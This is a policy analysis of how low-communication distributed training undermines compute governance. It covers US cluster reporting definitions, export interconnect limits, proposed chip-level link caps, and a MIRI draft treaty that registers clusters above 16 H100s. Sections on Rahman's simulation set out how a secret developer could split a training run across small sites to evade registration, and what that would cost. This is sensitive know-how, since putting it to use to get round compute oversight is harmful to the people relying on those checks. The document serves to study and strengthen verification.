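Training-compute thresholds count a run's total arithmetic wherever it takes place. Other rules and proposals depend on how chips are connected, because until recently large-scale training needed thousands of chips in one place with very fast links between them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used connections to define which groups of chips their owners had to report. US export rules used them to define which chips companies could sell to China, and researchers have proposed building communication limits into chips. Low-communication training weakens the reasoning behind these connection-based rules and proposals.

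### The definition of a cluster

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, drafted regulations to make these reports regular. The draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), changed the definition of such a cluster.

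| Condition | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | None |
| Links | "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | The same, but "greater than 300 Gbit/s" |
| Capacity | "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |

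The bureau dropped the co-location wording in the draft without giving a reason. It kept the phrase "data center networking" but did not define it. If the phrase covers only the cables inside a data centre, the location condition effectively remains. Elsewhere in the same notice, the bureau described the proposed condition simply as "networking", which suggests a wider meaning.

Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of fast links joins them. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even if A and C have no direct link. The rule needs this wording to cover large clusters, where no machine connects directly to all the others.

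The draft's higher speed threshold would have made little difference to new clusters, since Rahman says links of 400 gigabits per second or more are standard in modern data centres. But a cluster with 200-gigabit-per-second links would have counted under the order and not under the draft, even if all its machines were in one building.

### How many chips reach 10²⁰

At the H100's 16-bit speed, reaching the capacity threshold takes

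10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

This is the usual reading, but the order did not specify how many bits each number should have. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Its rated speed doubles again with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros when half the numbers are zeros arranged in a regular pattern.

| What counts | Speed of one H100 (operations per second) | H100s needed for 10²⁰ |
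|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 990 trillion | 101,000 |
| 8-bit operations | 1,980 trillion | 50,500 |
| 8-bit operations with sparsity | 3,960 trillion | 25,300 |

The draft excluded sparsity, which ruled out the last reading. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, as manufacturers already do. But it did not specify whether to measure speed at 8 or 16 bits, so a company with 60,000 H100s could not have been sure whether it had to report them. The words "theoretical maximum" arguably favour 8-bit, the faster format.

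### One building or three sites

Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s in one building, with 400-gigabit links between the machines. The chips' combined capacity is 1.19 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so the company has to report them under either definition.

Suppose the company cannot get enough electricity for that building and instead puts 40,000 chips at each of three sites. It connects the sites at 5 gigabits per second, the top link speed in Google DeepMind's test of Decoupled DiLoCo across four US regions.

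| | One building | Three sites |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in total | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Combined capacity (16-bit operations per second) | 1.19 × 10²⁰ | 1.19 × 10²⁰ |
| Capacity of the largest site | 1.19 × 10²⁰ | 0.40 × 10²⁰ |
| Cluster under the 2023 order | Yes | No |
| Cluster under the 2024 draft | Yes | No |
| Above 10²⁰ if the rule adds up the owner's chips | Yes | Yes |

Counting 8-bit operations would not change the draft's result, because each site would still have only 0.79 × 10²⁰.

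The three sites could do almost the same work as the single building. At 40% of their rated speed, 120,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. Making up the loss that Charles and colleagues measured when they trained on four nodes would take roughly 6% more compute, or another day or two.

The three sites fall outside the order's definition because it covers only machines in "a single datacenter" connected at "over 100 Gbit/s". The draft removed the single-datacenter condition but kept a speed condition. It could have covered a run that exchanges gradients at every step over very fast fibre, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, if such fibre counts as data centre networking. It would not have covered the low-communication version, which can use connections at least a hundred times slower than 300 gigabits per second for models of the sizes DeepMind studied.

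Lowering the speed threshold to 1 gigabit per second would not have solved this. Almost any two commercial data centres could connect at that speed, so under the words "transitively connected" they would all have counted as a single cluster covering much of the internet, with thousands of owners, none of whom would possess the whole cluster.

The order separately required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations regardless of location, so the company in the example would still have had to disclose a run of that size. But the government would not have received the cluster report, which shows how much computing power a company has before that power is used and also covers owners who train no models themselves.

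The location wording weakened the order more for foreign customers of US cloud providers, because there it also narrowed the training-compute threshold. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre. A foreign customer could have trained a model with 10²⁷ operations on chips rented at three sites, and the model would not have met the definition.

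### Adding up capacity by owner or by run

The simplest fix is to count all the chips that one person or company controls, wherever they are. The draft already placed the reporting duty on people and organisations rather than buildings. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. A revised rule could require a report from anyone in that group whose machines have a combined capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. The company with three sites would then report all 120,000 chips.

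This would cover some companies that don't use their chips to train large models, but not many. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which is enough for at most 155 owners with 101,000 each. The real number would be far smaller, since the largest companies own much more than that. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in its draft, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

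Adding up chips by owner misses rented ones. If a start-up rents 40,000 chips from each of three companies, it owns none of them, and no single company's share reaches the threshold. A rule could instead add up all the machines that work on the same training run. The developer knows which machines those are, and under the draft it would have had to notify the bureau each quarter of any run above 10²⁶ operations that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau could have asked for a list of sites without changing the definition of a cluster, because the draft did not limit its questions to the topics it named.

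An authority that wants warning of large runs needs a total for each owner, because this shows what runs would be possible, including on chips that are idle or busy with other work. To catch compute structuring through rented machines, it needs a total for each run, which shows what a developer is actually doing with chips from several owners.

Neither count would have required a report on Covenant-72B, whose network ran at about 1/1,300 of the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. In a much larger decentralised run, it might be that no single participant owns enough chips to report, and only the run's total reaches the threshold. The draft's definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons", which could help an authority treat such a network as a single body. But the reporting duty applied only to US persons, and most of a network's participants could be elsewhere.

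The bureau had little chance to test any of this. It collected its first information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the draft as unfinished that November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 20 January 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, according to a note in the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces.

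### The interconnect limit in the export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed link speed from its export rules less than two weeks before Biden signed an order that relied on link speed.

It had introduced the limit a year earlier, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule restricted sales to China of chips that both calculated and communicated very fast. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the communication limit as 600 gigabytes per second, totalled across both directions and all the chip's connections except those to its working memory. A chip with slower links could still be exported freely, however fast it calculated.

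The limit was meant to let buyers use chips singly or in small groups while making it hard to combine them into a supercomputer. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that kept their speed at AI arithmetic but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s. The slower links made the engineers' work harder, but DeepSeek still completed a training run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

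The limit was also far too high to affect training across distant sites. It was 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, or 2,400 gigabits per second each way, which is 480 times the speed of the fastest links in DeepMind's test across four regions. The gap is even larger in practice because the export limit applied to a single chip, while each of DeepMind's links served a whole site.

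In October 2023, the bureau announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that it would stop using "interconnect bandwidth" to identify restricted chips. A chip would instead need a licence if it exceeded either the old limit on computing speed or a new one on performance density, which is computing speed relative to the chip's area. The bureau cited public comments, recent technology and its review of the first rule's effects. It added in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that the new text simplified the necessary calculations.

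The density limit was designed to stop buyers from getting around the speed limit with a larger number of smaller chips, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the concern was people who "string them together" to reach similar performance. The 2023 rule also covered the A800 and H800, because their slow links no longer exempted them.

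This was an improvement for distributed training, because a limit on a chip's computing speed or density applies whether the buyer puts the chips in one building or fifty, and regulators don't have to assume anything about how the chips will communicate.

### Chips restricted to an approved group

The bureau continued to consider limiting links between chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that it used the 2023 export rule to ask the public for technical ways to stop buyers from using restricted chips "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train dangerous models.

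Sastry and colleagues describe one such design, in which the manufacturer would build each chip to exchange data at full speed with a group of pre-authorised chips but only very slowly with any others. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND analysed a design of this kind in 2024 and called it a "fixed set". Because the restriction is part of the hardware, it would stay with the chip when the owner sold or moved it, and it would be harder to remove than a software restriction.

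Fixed sets could let a government allow more sales. Under export controls, authorities have to judge buyers by country or organisation because they can't reliably see what buyers do with the chips afterwards. This blocks harmless scientific work along with military projects, and it gives the excluded countries a reason to develop their own chips. With fixed sets, a foreign university could have a few hundred chips that worked normally, and the seller would not have to worry about somebody later combining them with thousands of others.

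Sastry and colleagues present the design as a direction for research and leave open how slow the outside connection should be. Covenant-72B illustrates how difficult that choice is. In each 20-minute round, each participant sent a 2-gigabyte update and downloaded 19 others of about that size. Spread evenly over the round, that is about 13 megabits per second out and 250 in, or roughly 30 megabits per second for each of the participant's eight chips. A limit of 1 gigabit per second per chip would be more than 30 times too high to stop such a run.

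A model with a trillion parameters would need about 14 times as much data per update, but larger groups of chips could share the load, and further compression would reduce the amount of data. Any limit based on today's methods could therefore become too loose within a few years, and the manufacturer could not easily tighten it in chips it had already sold.

### The burden of a total block

Only a limit that lets no data leave the group of chips would certainly stop low-communication training, but it would make the chips useless for most purposes. People who rent chips reach them over a network, and companies that run a model for customers have to receive questions and send back answers.

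Even a very strict limit would disrupt uses other than training. A chatbot could work over a slow connection once its model was loaded, because sending text takes almost no capacity. But a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so loading each new version at 250 megabits per second would take about 18 hours. Users who work with images, video or scientific measurements would be worse off because they move much more data than a chatbot does. The hardware couldn't exempt them, because it couldn't distinguish an encrypted training update from any other encrypted file.

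Fixed groups also create problems when chips break. If each chip fails once a year, a group of 1,000 has nearly three failures a day. Many failures need only a restart, but if one in ten required a new chip, the owner would have to add a replacement to the approved group about every four days. Someone would have to authorise each replacement, and if the procedure were simple, the owner could also use it to enlarge the group.

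Sastry and colleagues warn that limits on links between chips could unintentionally harm climate simulations and other large scientific calculations, which can need thousands of chips with fast links. They want designs that don't affect consumers, which should be possible because connecting thousands of chips does not improve a video game.

### How much link limits still slow a run

Link limits can be useful even if they don't stop a training run, because they make it less efficient. If 100,000 chips can communicate quickly only within groups, each group becomes a node in a low-communication run, and smaller groups mean more nodes. Epoch AI's naive rule for the effect of adding nodes gives the following penalties.

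| Chips in each group | Number of groups | Compute needed for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 times as much |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.8 times |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6 times |

These figures are as uncertain as the rule they are based on. They also leave out memory, which limits model size when groups are small.

In Rahman's simulations, reaching the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP on many small sites with connections of only 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as doing it at one site. Rahman does not consider this a substantial barrier.

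Tripling the cost is an inconvenience for a rich company or a government, but it might matter more under export controls, where a buyer can't just order more chips. If a country needs three times as many chips for the same model, the effect is roughly the same as cutting its supply by two-thirds. Better algorithms would gradually cancel this effect, making up for a factor of 3 in about 13 months at the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

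Generating attempts in reinforcement learning and running a finished model for customers would hardly slow down, because both need fast links only among the few chips that hold one copy of the model. A fixed set would therefore slow pre-training the most and have the least effect on the stages that are already easiest to distribute.

### Whether the hardware could enforce a limit

No manufacturer sells chips with a fixed set, and an effective version would have to control every route by which data can leave the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the options. The H100 already has counters that record how much data passes over its links to other chips and the rest of the server. A manufacturer could add logic that enforces a maximum specified in a licence. This would be cheap, but Ansari considers it the weakest design against a determined opponent, because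 Nvidia built the counters for debugging and software can access them.

A stronger design puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it checks all instructions and data going in or out. Researchers have not established how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls that meter computation, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A fixed set would face a similar wait, during which millions of chips without any such control would remain in service.

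The same review describes a different approach, the "Global Compute Pause Button", which Ramiah and colleagues propose. They would give each chip a tamper-proof cap on the number of operations it performs, after which it stops. They combine this with offline licensing and a chip registry. Ansari thinks this kind of metering still requires research, and he cites another group's finding that nobody has built a working prototype.

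If a cap on operations could be made to work, distributed training would weaken it much less than it would weaken a cap on links. A chip uses up its allowance at the same rate wherever it is, and the extra compute that a distributed run needs would exhaust the allowances sooner. A developer could still combine the allowances of many chips, so whoever issued the licences would have to add them up by owner or by run, as with the cluster reports. The chip would also need some way to distinguish training from other work, or the cap would eventually stop chips used by hospitals and search engines too.

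### Memory bandwidth and links inside a node

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the networking equipment inside each node and on the latency and bandwidth of the chips' memory (bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write its working memory). Low-communication methods don't reduce the traffic within a node.

Inside a node, several chips usually share one copy of the model and exchange intermediate results many times in every step. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether savings like DiLoCo's are possible there. If they aren't, limits on these links will remain effective wherever the nodes are. Judging by the H800, such a limit would probably have to be well below 400 gigabytes per second to make much difference. The speed Orion-100B reached with a model split between single chips in different data centres is a reason to doubt that these limits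 will remain effective.

Limits on memory are harder for a developer to work around, because every chip needs memory constantly. Kryś and colleagues also note that very fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. The 2022 export limit explicitly excluded connections to memory from its count.

But a limit on memory bandwidth would probably restrict the use of models more than their training. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. When it generates text for a single user at 16 bits per parameter, it performs only about one operation for each byte it reads, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Halving the bandwidth would nearly halve its speed. In pre-training, the chip uses each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens at once, so reducing the bandwidth would slow it much less.

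This makes limiting memory bandwidth a promising way to control large-scale use of models and reinforcement learning, where most of the computation consists of generating text. Limits on outside links barely affect these activities. Limiting memory bandwidth would again burden lawful users, since a chip with slow memory generates text more slowly whether its owner has eight chips or 100,000.

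## A proposed treaty that registers every cluster above 16 H100 chips

The 2023 US rule set its capacity threshold at about 100,000 H100s, so a company could stay below it by dividing a very large cluster between a few sites. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, sets the threshold at only 16 H100-equivalents. Robi Rahman, who also works at MIRI, concluded that a rich developer could get around even that limit by spreading a training run over many small sites, and then assessed which countermeasures would make this harder.

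### What the agreement would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe, which the drafters think could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

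| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute at which the ban starts, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable. The limit is stricter for older models with open weights because governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but they can forbid large improvements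 to it.

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility would have to approve the run in writing. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, falls in this range, but its organisers could not have met these conditions because they had no single facility to open to inspectors and didn't know who all the participants were.

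The treaty also requires countries to register every "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition sets no minimum speed or maximum distance, so it covers low-communication training, which the US definitions missed. A developer who split a run between small unregistered sites would therefore be breaking the treaty, but this would be difficult to detect.

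Each country would have 120 days to locate its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of chip types, quantities, serial numbers, locations and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. A large data centre could stay where it is. Owners would keep their property, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

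### Why the limit is 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and half the chips' top speed, which they call optimistic but realistic, 16 H100s perform

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, an unregistered cluster of this size would reach the monitored range, which starts at 10²² FLOP, in about a week. It would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins.

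The drafters also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The 16-chip limit is already well below the size they are confident authorities could detect, and they say it might have to fall to 8.

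With newer chips, even a small cluster exceeds the threshold. By Rahman's figures, a single machine with eight of Nvidia's latest-generation chips is as fast as about 18 H100s. Every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least one such machine, so each would have had to register a cluster. The world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents could form up to 980,000 clusters of the minimum size, though the real number would be much smaller because most chips are in large data centres.

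As algorithms improve, the same limit would give less protection. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two, and it would soon cover home computers. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient, although its drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

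### Testing the limit

Rahman imagined a well-funded developer who wants to train a large model in secret while this treaty is in force. Each of the developer's sites has at most 16 H100-equivalents of computing power and a connection of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average US household's download speed. The authorities study satellite images, power use and internet traffic, and inspect suspicious premises.

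The developer can take up to two years. Rahman calculated this limit with a formula from Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here T is the longest sensible training time in years, and the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A run that takes longer than T is outperformed by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At recent rates (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year), the natural logarithms add up to 2.67, and T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumed that the treaty would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises T to 740 days. The more the treaty slows AI, the longer a violator can train before the model is out of date.

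The simulator then calculates three quantities.

1. Nominal compute is every operation the chips perform for the run, by the usual formula 6 × N × D.
2. Compute after distribution losses is nominal compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, η. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart, which alone can leave between 15% and 90% of the compute. Exchanging updates rarely costs another 2% to 10%, and compressing them costs about 1%. If several sites share one copy of the model, there is a further loss.
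3. Effective compute is the second quantity multiplied by another factor, χ, for the wrong balance between model size and data. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small one on far more text than is efficient.

Rahman looked for the cheapest way to reach each threshold after distribution losses.

| Target | Nominal compute | After distribution losses | Effective compute | Hardware bill |
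|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Distributed training at 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as training at a single site. Training at 10²⁶ FLOP costs over 120 times as much as at 10²⁵ but gives only 3.3 times the effective compute. These costs exclude electricity, premises and staff.

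The result at 10²⁴ FLOP provides little evidence about distributed training, because by the treaty's arithmetic one unregistered cluster could reach that total in two years. Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", but the table does not support this. An effective compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a model from 2025. A secret developer with better algorithms than OpenAI had then might make up the difference, but the simulation doesn't model that.

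Effective compute may understate how useful such a model would be. Companies often train small models for longer than is efficient because they are cheaper to run afterwards, and Rahman thinks the factor χ penalises moderate overtraining too heavily. However, the run at 10²⁶ FLOP involves far more than moderate overtraining.

### How reliable the estimates are

Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained with at most 16 copies. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The fit leaves out the tests with 64 and 128 nodes, which found a larger penalty for averaging copies. When Rahman used more cautious values for the penalty for splitting a model between sites, effective compute in the largest runs fell by almost half.

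Covenant-72B provides one check on the simulator at a larger scale. Its training run compressed updates 146-fold with little apparent harm. Rahman had assumed only 16-fold compression, and changed the setting to 150. The model's good test scores are weaker support for the simulator than Rahman suggests, because better training text may explain them.

Other assumptions favour the developer. A run at 10²⁶ FLOP needs tens of trillions of unique tokens of good text, more than anyone has so far collected from the open web. The developer also has to keep the project secret for up to two years. Rahman found that a six-month run would produce a weaker model but still exceed the legal thresholds by a wide margin.

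The conversion from prediction error to FLOP relies on research with models trained with at most 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so it could be wrong in either direction. The cost estimates for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP are therefore reasonable, but the one for 10²⁶ is closer to an informed guess. Scher gave Rahman extensive feedback on the paper, and nobody outside MIRI has yet published a comparable test.

### A rich developer or a crowd

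Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough compute this decade to match the leading companies. This is compatible with Rahman's argument because Epoch AI was writing about networks like the one behind Covenant-72B, which must attract and pay independent participants. Rahman's developer is a single organisation that buys all the chips and controls the whole training run, so the run is distributed but not decentralised. The developer doesn't need to recruit strangers, but it needs a lot of money and has to keep its own staff quiet.

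Few organisations could spend $3.8 billion on a secret model. A large company could, but it would risk its whole business and would have little reason to while it can legally train a better model in a normal data centre. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive today and expects it to matter only if regulation becomes much tighter. Under a treaty like this one, the most plausible developer at that scale is a government or a company protected by one. Thousands of firms and wealthy individuals could afford a secret model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

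### Ratings of the countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well each would work if governments adopted it, and recommends the first four in the table. The ratings are judgements, although the simulator's results support the rating for the memory limit.

| Countermeasure | Burden on others | Effect against states | Effect against private actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Low | Medium | High |
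| Short-notice inspections | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | Very low | Low | High |
| Caps on internet speed | Extreme | Low | High |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Medium | Very low | Very low |

Caps on internet speed would seriously slow distributed training only if they were set far below the speeds households already have. Monitoring traffic fails because encryption hides what the sites send and the amount of data is unremarkable. The chip registry has the best ratings, partly because a distributed run wastes compute and so needs more chips, whose absence from the registry could be noticed.

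No measure has a high rating against states. A government that wants to break the treaty runs the police, the tax office and the national chip registry, and can punish anyone who talks to foreigners. Rahman argues that the recommended measures work better together. This is plausible for private developers, who have to get past several independent authorities, but less convincing for a state, which could weaken most of the measures at once.

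### Limiting memory as well as speed

Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed. If a rule counts only speed, a developer can choose chips with a lot of memory, stay under the limit and still train a fairly large model at each site. Rahman proposes closing this gap by also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips.

The posted treaty text already includes this memory limit, although Rahman describes the treaty as counting computing power alone. According to the treaty's notes, the limit is meant to prevent illicit distributed training, so the drafters appear to have accepted the idea.

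In the simulation, the largest model that fits on one unregistered site shrinks from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer can then either train the smaller model for much longer than is efficient or split a larger model between sites, which wastes compute and takes more sites. For a model of the same quality, the developer needs about five times as many sites, and the cost of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP rises from $31 million to roughly $46 million.

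The extra $15 million would not deter someone already willing to spend $31 million. The larger number of sites matters more, because the developer has to rent, equip and maintain five times as many without attracting attention.

Rahman expects the memory limit to be a small burden on everyone else because research workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers, which have 640 gigabytes, are well below it. But an eight-chip machine of the latest generation has about 1,500 gigabytes, so a university laboratory that buys one would have to register it. Raising the limit to exempt such laboratories would also let a violator train larger models at each site.

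### Why more sites mean more witnesses

A small team can run a single data centre and keep others out, but a training run spread across hundreds of sites needs people to buy equipment, sign leases, install machines and replace broken parts at each one. Rahman points out that any of these people could report the project.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting, the chance that at least one of them does is

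1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People who know | Chance of a report if p is 1% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

If five times as many sites meant that five times as many people knew, the memory limit could raise the chance of a report from 18% to 63%. This is the main reason Rahman recommends the two measures together.

Real projects would differ from the formula in several ways. One crew can look after many sites, so the number of people may grow more slowly than the number of sites. A technician who installs a server may not know what it will be used for. Registration helps because a technician who knows that large clusters must be on a public or official list can notice that one is missing. People's decisions also depend on one another, since staff who see a colleague punished for speaking up will be less willing to do the same. A state can also choose loyal people for a secret project.

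### Rewards for whistleblowers

Whistleblower programmes need no new chips and could start at once. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. That programme has recovered billions of dollars.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same approach to export controls by setting up a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version, informants would receive 10% to 30% of any fine above $1 million that resulted from their information. Non-US citizens could also claim rewards, which matters because smuggled chips pass through many countries. Employees could sue an employer who retaliated against them.

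The Senate unanimously passed its version of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved the companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, lists no action since. Congress often attaches smaller bills to its annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the text released on 8 December, but the whistleblower programme is not among them. If the House does not pass the programme in some form before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

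Even if the Act passes, it will cover only illegal exports, so someone who reported a secret training run on legally purchased chips would receive nothing. Rahman wants a parallel programme for unauthorised training, but the United States has no ban on large training runs for such a programme to enforce.

The lack of a ban also weakens legal protection for whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws did not help them, because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would partly solve this problem by giving employees a clear violation to report.

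Rewards would also have to be large enough to offset what informants could lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 13, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. An informant would earn between $1 million and $3 million from a $10 million fine, but only after the government had proved its case and collected the money. A volunteer or contractor with no shares has less to lose, and a distributed run would probably need more contractors than a normal one.

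### Inspections at short notice

The treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site with little warning. Rahman cites as precedent an arrangement under which the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011. With so few visits, inspectors would have little chance of finding a small hidden site at random. They would need a lead from an informant, a financial record or the chip registry.

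A successful inspection of one site could reveal others, because its machines have to exchange updates with machines elsewhere and may hold records of them. But with newer training methods, a run can continue after losing a site, and the operator might move the remaining equipment. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

The treaty's decision-making rules could prevent challenge inspections. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, approves these inspections, and the article that creates the council requires it to decide by consensus. On a literal reading, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would still be informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that other countries could presume that a government that refuses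 to cooperate is breaking the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Advance notice of inspections matters within countries too. The Chip Security Act, which Congress has considered as part of the defence bill, lists "periodic on-site audits" among several ways to check that exported chips are where they should be. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that people can remove incriminating equipment if they know when auditors will come. The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, but the version that a House committee passed in March does not require them.

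Another option is to station inspectors permanently at known sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, questioning them and examining the hardware, much as inspectors already do at nuclear power plants and banks. This would make declared data centres harder to misuse, but it would reveal undeclared ones only if employees had heard about them.

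### Following the money

Buying chips creates invoices, bank transfers and customs records. Money-laundering investigators detect split bank deposits by looking for many small transactions that lead back to the same person or company, and Rahman expects such methods to work against compute structuring too. An AI authority could audit organisations with unexplained spending on chips, buildings or electricity.

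This works best for the largest runs. Rahman thinks private buyers in market economies could not easily hide purchases on that scale. Without a tip, investigators would have almost no chance of detecting a $1.6 million purchase.

The treaty would require approval for every transfer of AI chips and would track new chips from the factory, so any purchase without a matching approval would be suspicious, whatever its size. For chips already in private hands, it asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, because the drafters expect few such chips to remain once all clusters are registered.

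Financial investigation is much less useful against governments, which can pay through secret budgets and control their own banking regulators. Other countries' intelligence agencies might still notice the purchases, especially if the chips come from abroad.

### Six layers of verification

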